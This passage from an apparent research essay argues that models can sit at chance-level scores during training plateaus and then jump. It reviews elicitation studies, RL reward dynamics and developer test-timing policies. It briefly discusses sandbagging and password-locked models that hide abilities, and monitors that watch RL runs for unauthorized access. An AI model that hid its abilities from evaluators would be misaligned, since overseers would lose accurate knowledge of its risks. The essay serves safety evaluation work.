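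These numbers are probably near the minimum effort needed to unlock a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock by training than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also finds earlier locked models easy to unlock, and introduces new ones that are harder to unlock by either prompting or training. A model in the middle of a plateau is a different case because it has no finished skill to unlock.

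### Checkpoints that score at chance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied models that fail a test because they haven't had enough pretraining. They tested each checkpoint of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, first with examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on the task. With prompting alone, the checkpoints of the smallest model did little or no better than guessing. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, they scored below 3%, compared with 2.6% for always giving the most common answer.

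As pretraining loss falls, the prompted score stays flat up to a certain point and then climbs. The fine-tuned score follows the same pattern but starts climbing at a higher loss, in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, the climb starts at a still higher loss. Some checkpoints that failed the prompted test therefore passed after fine-tuning, sometimes on only a few hundred examples. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints' scores stayed flat, with only trivial gains from fine-tuning, such as learning which answers are common. On CoLA, a test of grammar, fine-tuning on all the data raised every checkpoint's score above the flat level.

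As controls, Snell and colleagues tried two methods on MMLU that don't change the weights. Neither putting five examples in the prompt instead of none nor training a short string of artificial prompt vectors moved the start of the climb. But a very restricted change to the weights, which adds the simplest possible correction to each weight matrix, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. The success of such a small change is some evidence that the ability was already there, though a small correction could also supply one missing step. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals a latent ability or speeds up a change that was already under way.

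The shift is regular enough to support a forecast. With D fine-tuning examples, the climb starts at a pretraining loss of roughly

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to models that still fail the prompted test. Setting D to the number of examples in a prompt gives the loss at which prompting alone should begin to work. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the forecasts for four benchmarks missed by between 0.003 and 0.064. For MMLU the forecast was 1.86 and the true value 1.81, well below the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found in their own models. The method worked about four times ahead in training compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice ahead on the other two tests.

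The forecast was also sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples of that data at each size. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the forecast missed by 0.04 with one set of samples and by 1.56 with the other, an error large enough to make it useless. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% without fine-tuning, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The forecast put the start of real improvement at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but the series had no model larger than 70 billion to test this.

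In these experiments, a chance-level score under prompting was poor evidence of how a model would perform after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Failure after fine-tuning is more informative because fine-tuned performance starts to improve before prompted performance does. A model that still fails after fine-tuning is therefore some way from succeeding with prompting alone.

### Why rare success causes a plateau

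Fine-tuning of this kind needs correct solutions for the model to copy, and for some dangerous tasks nobody has them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so a problem provides no training signal if every attempt fails.

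A model with just two possible responses, one right and one wrong, is enough to show why this leads to plateaus. Let p be the probability of the right response, set by one adjustable number z through the S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward is 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is p. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), so gradient ascent raises z at that rate. Each small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

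dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, one factor of p comes from rewards being rare. The other comes from the S-shaped function being almost flat at that end, so the same change in z hardly changes p. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) derived a more general formula for a model that chooses among many tokens. With one right and one wrong token, both sampled, it reduces to the same expression times a constant.

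Starting from p₀, the time to reach a success rate of one half is

t = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

When p₀ is small, the first term is much larger than the others, so the wait is about 1/p₀. The last column of the table is for training on worked solutions, which is discussed below.

| Starting success rate p₀ | Chance of no success in 1,000 attempts | Time to one half with rewards | Time to one half with worked solutions |
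|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically zero | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 10,017 | 10.2 |

In the bottom row, p has doubled by the middle of the wait and is still 0.001 after 90% of it. The rise in p from 1% to 99% takes about 2% as long as the wait. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success at the start, and still an 82% chance at the halfway point.

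The equation describes the average over many attempts. A real run with 768 attempts per step and a success rate of 0.0001 would produce about one success every 13 steps, so its early progress would be uneven. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the scores in each group. For groups of 16 attempts, this makes early growth about four times as fast, but the wait is still proportional to 1/p₀.

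### Where the likeness to a hidden direction ends

While p is small, this is the same equation as for a single hidden direction with an information exponent of 3, where the overlap m grows at a rate proportional to m². In both cases, the wait is inversely proportional to the starting value.

However, a random start in d dimensions sets the initial overlap at around 1/√d, while the initial success rate p₀ depends on what the model learned in pretraining. That rate can be so low that no practical number of attempts would produce a success. An overlap of 0.01 hardly changes the loss, but a success rate of 0.01 gives a score of 1%, so an evaluator can measure p by sampling enough attempts.

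*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple learner that earns rewards only near a target. If the learner starts far from the target relative to the target's width, a slightly worse start can make learning exponentially slower. So two checkpoints that look about equally bad may need very different amounts of further training.

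*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies training that penalizes errors and lets the model decline to answer. It describes the resulting plateau as "a slow manifold, not a trap", and emphasizes the plateau's length relative to the training budget. In one run, sampled responses escaped the plateau at about time 11,500, while the most likely response recovered only between 30,000 and 50,000. An evaluation that checked only the most likely response would have shown a plateau about three to four times as long.

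### A flat run that ended near 100%

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a plateau of this kind in a language model. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which robots carry strips of colored tape and the player builds a factory to sort them. The researchers invented a programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In the main set, a program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors and reject all others. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in this set, even with 128 attempts at each.

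When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, the model did not improve, because it produced none to reward. They then spent about 100 steps rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1%, and more training with partial credit did not help. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and the rate remained below 1% for about another 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

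Sun and colleagues call this pattern grokking, but the score on the training puzzles was flat too, so it resembles an ordinary plateau more than the delayed generalization that Power and colleagues gave that name. At 768 attempts per step, the model made about 420,000 attempts before its success rate jumped. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps took 16 high-end chips about three days, so reaching the jump took roughly 630 chip-hours, a small amount of computing for a developer. An evaluator who stopped this training after 500 steps would have reported a success rate below 1%.

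The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model, with a second set of puzzles, and with programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200. On the second set of puzzles, performance collapsed when training continued past the point of success, so the latest checkpoint isn't always the most capable. On a harder set, training with partial credit never produced a complete solution. That model may have needed a longer run, or the puzzles may have been too hard for it.

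It is harder to say whether the skill was new. The notation was new, and the trained model solved puzzles that were not in its training set. But 12,800 failures, 128 on each of 100 test puzzles, rule out only an average success rate above about 0.02%, so the rate could still have been 0.001%. The simulation experiment suggests that some of the gain came from combining skills learned separately. After training on separate skills, such as a moving container and gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems in several combinations it hadn't practiced, up from nearly zero. It stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of insight, such as paths that repeat perfectly.

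### Partial credit, easier tasks and worked solutions

Partial credit helps because it breaks one very rare success into several less rare ones. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a success rate of 0.01, so the model completes both once in 10,000 attempts. If training rewards only the complete solution, the equations give a wait of about 5,200 before the success rate on each step reaches one half. If training rewards each step separately, the wait is about 108. Sun and colleagues found that a short period of partial credit also made training faster and steadier when the starting success rate was low but not zero.

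If a model never fully solves a task, training has to give it credit for something other than complete success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a map with ten arms of ten points each and asked for the path from the center to the tip of one arm. The model never found it, and plain reinforcement learning and three methods meant to help when rewards are rare all left its success rate at zero, even when the two slowest ran about five times as long. On a map with three arms of three points, where the model started at about 20% success, all four methods worked.

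Two of the three special methods judge each step by how often attempts continuing from it succeed. If none succeeds, every step looks equally worthless. In DELTA, by contrast, a program could pass some test cases without passing them all. For one of the two methods, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried having a stronger model judge the steps. This gave a signal at around half of the steps, but the trained model often ended up repeating the same characters or words.

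Adding easier maps, with five arms of five points, to the training data let the model learn the hard maps without any change to the algorithm. A model trained on equal parts easier and hard maps reached about 85% on the hard maps. One trained only on the easier maps reached about 65% on the hard maps without having trained on them. An evaluator who trained the original model only on the hard maps would have concluded that it couldn't learn them.

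But the easier task has to teach a skill that the harder task needs. On maps with two arms of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. On maps with five arms of two points, it learned to look up a neighboring point. Neither habit helped on the hard maps. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on intermediate puzzles instead of giving partial credit. Puzzles about matching color patterns led to near-mastery of the main set, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

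Worked solutions shorten the wait most of all. Supervised fine-tuning raises the logarithm of the right response's probability, and its signal doesn't depend on the model finding that response by itself. In the two-response model, this removes one factor of p:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

The wait then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀, as it does for a hidden direction with an exponent of 2. When p₀ is 0.0001, the wait is about 10 instead of 10,017. This comparison overstates the advantage of supervised training, because a real solution is a long text that the model may copy without learning the method behind it. Still, it explains why a few good solutions can help when a great many attempts don't. Sun and colleagues tried something related: they saved the model's own rare successes and showed them to the model again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level.

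### The case that training only sharpens

The evidence for new abilities is much weaker when reinforcement learning doesn't start from zero, and it usually doesn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

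| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems but slightly reduced the share it could solve at all. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Another comparison used the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. With up to 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

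Lucky guesses don't explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. The original model was also likely to write solutions like the trained model's, although this check covered only two problems. This evidence suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

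The two-response model predicts much of this result. Training should quickly raise the success rate on problems where it starts at 1% or more, and do almost nothing for problems where it starts at 0.01%. The run also gave each training problem only about 230 attempts (450 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each), so a problem that the original model couldn't solve in 256 attempts would probably never have earned a reward. Yue and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show what a run with a thousand times as many attempts would do. In DELTA each puzzle got only about 570 attempts before the jump, but all the puzzles required the same strategy, so one success could help with every other puzzle.

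The two findings are compatible, and part of the dispute is over what "within reach" means. DELTA shows a new ability if the phrase means one success in 256 attempts. If it means any nonzero probability, almost nothing a model writes would count as new, since even random text would eventually contain a solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The practical quantity for a safety evaluation is how much training it would take to make a failing model reliable, because a skill that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to near certainty changes the risk under either definition.

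### Longer runs and more attempts

Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that training runs like those of Yue and colleagues are too short. Their main example is ProRL, an NVIDIA method that trains a small model for thousands of steps. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL extended what the model could solve on a kind of letter puzzle that the model had done poorly on at first.

A companion report, *Scaling Up RL* by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 chip-hours, with gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The logic puzzle figure overstates the change in reasoning because the original model often put its answers inside the wrong markers, and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Learning the right format was easy. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made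 no meaningful progress, and the report attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

These gains came from more steps combined with changes to the training. When the researchers only extended the first stage, the score on one programming test dropped sharply. They restored progress by restarting the optimizer and resetting the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that training penalizes it for diverging from. They also added new data, changed the rewards and temporarily doubled the number of attempts. So "further training" can mean a series of interventions, and a flat score under one set of settings doesn't show what other settings would achieve.

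ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and more of the same training lowered its mathematics scores. This plateau came after large gains, unlike the plateaus before a skill appears. When Liu, Lu and colleagues continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem, the model improved again. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. Using larger groups alone reduces the number of steps needed but not the total number of attempts, much as larger batches do for a hidden direction.

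Their theory also suggests that when the model makes few attempts, rewarding the successful ones can take probability away from correct answers it did not try. In a simulated choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when the groups of attempts were small, but none did when the groups were very large. This may partly explain why Yue and colleagues' model, which made only 8 attempts per problem during training, could solve fewer problems afterward. They found that 32 attempts helped slightly at high k, but the trained model still fell behind the original.

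Training with help from a stronger model has a clearer record of adding abilities. Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. In models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, this raised both the single-attempt score and the score with 256 attempts. The new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. But it means an evaluator who tries only reinforcement learning on the target task could miss an ability that someone with access to a stronger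 model could add.

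## How developers time their tests and what a negative result can support

Developers cannot repeat such training experiments after every step of a run, so they have to decide in advance when to test, how hard to try to elicit abilities, and how much margin to leave below the level that calls for stronger safeguards. These choices determine how long a newly learned ability can go unnoticed.

### Anthropic's rules

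The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company used to settle these questions with numbers. Before October 2024, it repeated its assessments every three months, used 1% of compute for elicitation and aimed for a "6× buffer" between its models and the capability thresholds. The October 2024 version changed the interval to "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute, so using three times the compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute.

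The same revision dropped the 1% and 6× figures. Evaluators instead had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also considered the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise buffer. Plateaus are one reason to agree, because setting a buffer in compute requires estimating how much more training a model needs to reach the threshold, and a score at chance doesn't provide that estimate.

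These rules no longer apply. The version of the policy in force since July 8, 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report assessing its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy contains no fixed compute trigger, no requirement to fine-tune and no numerical margin.

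A trigger that depends on greater capability works poorly during a plateau, because a model on a plateau scores no better than the last one tested. Someone has to notice the jump in capability before the 30 days begin. The regular reports don't solve this problem, since they need only cover released models and internal models that Anthropic already considers significantly riskier. The policy sets no schedule for testing a model still in training.

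Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This matters because the report's argument about misalignment starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is itself a negative result.

### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's main rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous capability. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained its foundation. It also published a separate document on how its practices fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on AI transparency.

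On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

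"Cannot rule out" is a useful rule only when the results look inconclusive. OpenAI tightened its controls without proof that the ability was present, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. But a model in the middle of a plateau can fail every question on a well-made test, and evaluators may then confidently rule the ability out.

OpenAI also slowed its training that summer, partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of August 18, it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behavior and its safeguards. The smaller runs would provide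 weaker evidence about what a model would learn from the large run, because a short run can end during a plateau that a longer one would get past.

The company also began to monitor all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Automated detectors look for behavior such as unauthorized access or data theft, and use compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute they monitor. This could reveal a new ability between two scheduled tests, but only if the model uses it in a way the detectors recognize.

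In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a review would take place when a developer decides whether to continue training, rather than on a set date or after a set amount of compute. OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement it. The rule's usefulness for plateaus would depend on how often a run has to stop for review, since capabilities could jump several times during a single long run.

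### Calendar intervals and compute intervals

Setting the test interval by compute guards against fast training. If a developer obtains many more chips, a model can receive four times the training in a few weeks, and a test scheduled for six months later would come too late. Setting the interval by calendar time guards against improvements that need little or no training compute, such as better prompts, new tools or a new fine-tuning recipe. Over half a year, people may find ways to make a model much more capable without changing its weights.

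An example in Anthropic's policy allows a rough conversion between effective compute and calendar time. It defines baseline progress as a ninefold increase in effective compute per year and doubled progress as an 81-fold increase. Effective compute would then grow fourfold in about 7.6 months at the baseline rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate. A six-month calendar rule would therefore be stricter than the old 4× rule in the baseline case and looser in the faster one.

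The missed-share formula, from the model in which a network learns many separate skills, can show what these intervals might mean. The table assumes β = 1 and treats all growth in effective compute as if it came from training one network for longer.

| Time since the test | Growth at 9× a year | Missed share | Growth at 81× a year | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2× | 17% | 1.4× | 30% |
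| 3 months | 1.7× | 42% | 3× | 67% |
| 6 months | 3× | 67% | 9× | 89% |

For the old interval of 4×, the formula gives 75%. These illustrative figures come from a toy model and depend on how the developer uses the extra compute. Training a network twice as large on twice as much data also takes about four times the compute, but the number of training examples only doubles, so the formula gives 50%. If the gain comes from better algorithms, it doesn't correspond to any obvious number of extra steps.

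Some jumps would fall between tests under either kind of rule. The jump that Sun and colleagues produced on programming puzzles took roughly 630 chip-hours of reinforcement learning over a few days. That is far too little compute to quadruple the total used to train the model, and far less time than six months. Testing after each stage of post-training, if a rule required it, would have detected this jump, but only after it had happened.

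### Trends across successive models

Developers and outside evaluators can also look at how fast new models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

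At this pace, the leading time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. A correct finding that models can't complete a certain kind of long software project may thus be out of date by the next Risk Report. The estimated doubling time has also changed. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at about 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on its previous set of tasks. The November figure corresponds to about 110 days.

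None of this is evidence for or against plateaus within a training run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long human experts take on each task and fits a curve to each model's results. Each model contributes one horizon, and successive models differ in size, data and training methods. A newer model's horizon could be double an older one's whether the newer model improved steadily throughout training or gained most of its advantage in a few jumps near the end. The horizon also averages over many tasks, so it can rise smoothly while performance on individual tasks jumps, much as the total loss can.

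The trend is still useful for claims about later models. If a new model falls well below it on some kind of task, evaluators have a reason to check whether their prompts, tools or token limits held the model back.

### Forecasts from compute

Another way to forecast a later model's performance is to look at what models with similar training budgets have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models don't exceed, rather than the average score. This boundary rises with the logarithm of compute along an S-shaped curve.

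To test whether such boundaries last, they divided models dated up to March 2025 into four chronological groups, fitted a curve to one group and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, too many newer models exceeded the boundary, which kept rising as training methods improved. An instruction-following benchmark showed a smaller shift of the same kind in the earliest comparison.

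For a budget of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the estimated boundary is 54% on the hard mathematics problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Models that have had only pretraining already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics, where later training matters much more. An evaluator who tests a model right after pretraining therefore learns less about its eventual mathematical ability than about its eventual score on a knowledge exam.

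A capability boundary describes what developers have achieved so far, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a new kind of training could raise it. They also compared groups only over the range of compute that both covered, so the results don't show that the curves would predict a model trained with more compute than any before it. Developers of the largest models need that kind of prediction. The boundary also leaves out the top 2% of models by design, so it is a poor upper limit when a single very capable model could do serious harm.

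None of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous ability directly. Mathematics may be the better guide to cyberattacks and automated research, since both require long chains of reasoning, but this is a guess. If it is right, forecasts for these abilities will tend to be too low for the same reason.

### How to word each claim

When the invented network is tested at step 9,500, shortly before its plateau ends, the narrowest claim is that this checkpoint fails under these conditions. A developer could write, "The checkpoint at step 9,500 solved none of 200 problems, with one attempt at each, the listed tools and at most 30 million tokens per attempt." If the problems are a fair sample, the true success rate on problems of this kind is probably below 1.5%, the usual 95% confidence limit for no successes in 200 attempts.

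That sentence should include the token limit because the limit can determine the result. With a limit of 10 million tokens, every model would have failed AISI's simulated network attack. If scores were still rising at the limit, the report should include that too.

A claim that the model would still fail after modest further training needs to replace "modest" with a number and cite results from actual training. For example, a developer could write, "The score stayed at zero when we trained three copies for another 1,000 steps on the original data, and when we fine-tuned three copies on up to 3,000 worked solutions." For the invented network, the first of these experiments would probably have contradicted the claim, since the network's plateau ends at about step 10,000. The claim also needs to specify the kind of training, because reinforcement learning can leave a score at zero on a task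 that the model would learn from worked solutions or easier practice problems.

A developer with saved checkpoints could also report how often such claims have turned out to be wrong. Suppose it runs a broad set of tests on a checkpoint from 90% of the way through an earlier run, and the checkpoint fails 200 of them. If the final model passes six of those 200, the last 10% of training reversed 3% of the negative results. That rate may not apply to a particular dangerous ability, which may be rarer or harder than the rest, but it would give readers a measured starting point, and most of the data may already exist.

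A test of one checkpoint can't support a claim about later models without a forecast. The claim should state the forecast's conditions, for example, "We expect the next model to score below 5% if we train it with the same methods and no more than twice the compute." It should also say how well the forecasting method predicted past models' results. "Our models lack this ability" is too vague for any of the three claims because it doesn't specify which models, under what conditions or for how long.

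### What the remedies cost and catch

Testing more checkpoints reduces the time an ability can go unnoticed. The table covers a run tested from 1% of its length to the end, with total training growing by the same factor between tests. The last column assumes the model learns the ability just after one test and the next test detects it.

| Increase in training between tests | Number of tests | Time unnoticed, as a share of training so far |
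|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 9% |
| 2× | 8 | 50% |
| 4× | 5 | 75% |

Fifty full evaluations would be expensive, especially if each includes fine-tuning. A developer could run a quick automatic test at most checkpoints and a thorough one at a few. Repeated tests still find an ability only once it has appeared, because a developer can't tell from flat scores that a plateau is about to end.

Finer scoring can give some warning, though not for abilities like sparse parity. Partial credit mostly takes expert time, because someone has to divide the task into steps and decide what counts as success on each. Sampling many attempts takes little compute for short questions but a lot for long tasks. Detecting a success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, which at 30 million tokens each, as in the simulated network attack, would use 90 billion tokens for one task.

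Fine-tuning the same checkpoint at several budgets is probably the most informative remedy. An evaluator might use 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 worked solutions in separate runs. The five runs use 4,430 examples in total, about 48% more than the largest run alone, so the smaller runs add fairly little training time if time is proportional to the number of examples. If only the largest run succeeds, the evaluator learns roughly how much training an attacker would need. If all five fail, the result covers only training of this kind with up to 3,000 examples.

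Measuring the curve again at later checkpoints could also show an ability getting closer while the ordinary score stays flat. For example, one checkpoint might need 3,000 fine-tuning examples to pass, the next 1,000 and the one after that 300. An evaluator can measure this trend without knowing the mechanism inside the model, which most progress measures from small transformers require. The method relies on the pattern that Snell and colleagues found in the OpenLLaMA checkpoints. Their forecasts were sensitive to the sample of fine-tuning data, so an evaluator should repeat each run with different data and random seeds, which multiplies the compute needed. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks and may be risky to write.

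An expiry condition takes almost no effort to write. A report might specify that its negative findings lapse after six months, after 10% more training, or when the model gets a new set of tools, whichever comes first. The condition doesn't detect anything itself, but it stops a developer from using an old result to justify light safeguards on a model that has since changed. The harder part comes later, when the developer has to retest or treat the question as open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An expiry condition would have specified how much further training that judgment covered.

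The choice between these methods depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A developer about to continue a training run gains most from testing closely spaced checkpoints. A developer about to release a model's weights has more reason to fine-tune the model as part of testing, because it can't control what others do with the weights.

### Where testing can stop

One objection is that this kind of testing has no natural end. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps can always be told to try 2,000. With enough training, a model could learn many things it can't do now, and with unlimited training the result is really a new model. If every negative result is suspect until someone shows that no amount of further training would change it, no negative result can justify a decision.

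The best reply is to test for the training the model is likely to receive. For a model that stays on the developer's own computers, this means the training planned before the next test, plus any fine-tuning customers may do. If theft of the weights is a realistic threat, it also includes the training thieves could afford. Anthropic's 2024 rule about matching the expected efforts of attackers set a similar limit. The amount of training to test for is then limited, because a developer knows its own training plan and can estimate an attacker's budget.

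That figure shouldn't be too low. The jump in the programming puzzles took 630 chip-hours, which would cost less than $2,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. An evaluator who stops well below that amount has tested less training than a hobbyist could afford.

For models with published weights, the reply is weaker. Anyone can train them for as long as copies exist, including with methods invented after the evaluation. Setting a limit based on likely training therefore means predicting other people's resources and ingenuity. The developer can still state a budget, such as 10,000 chip-hours with today's methods, but can't withdraw the weights once the finding is out of date. Publishing a model therefore requires a wider safety margin than offering it through a service that the company can change or shut down.
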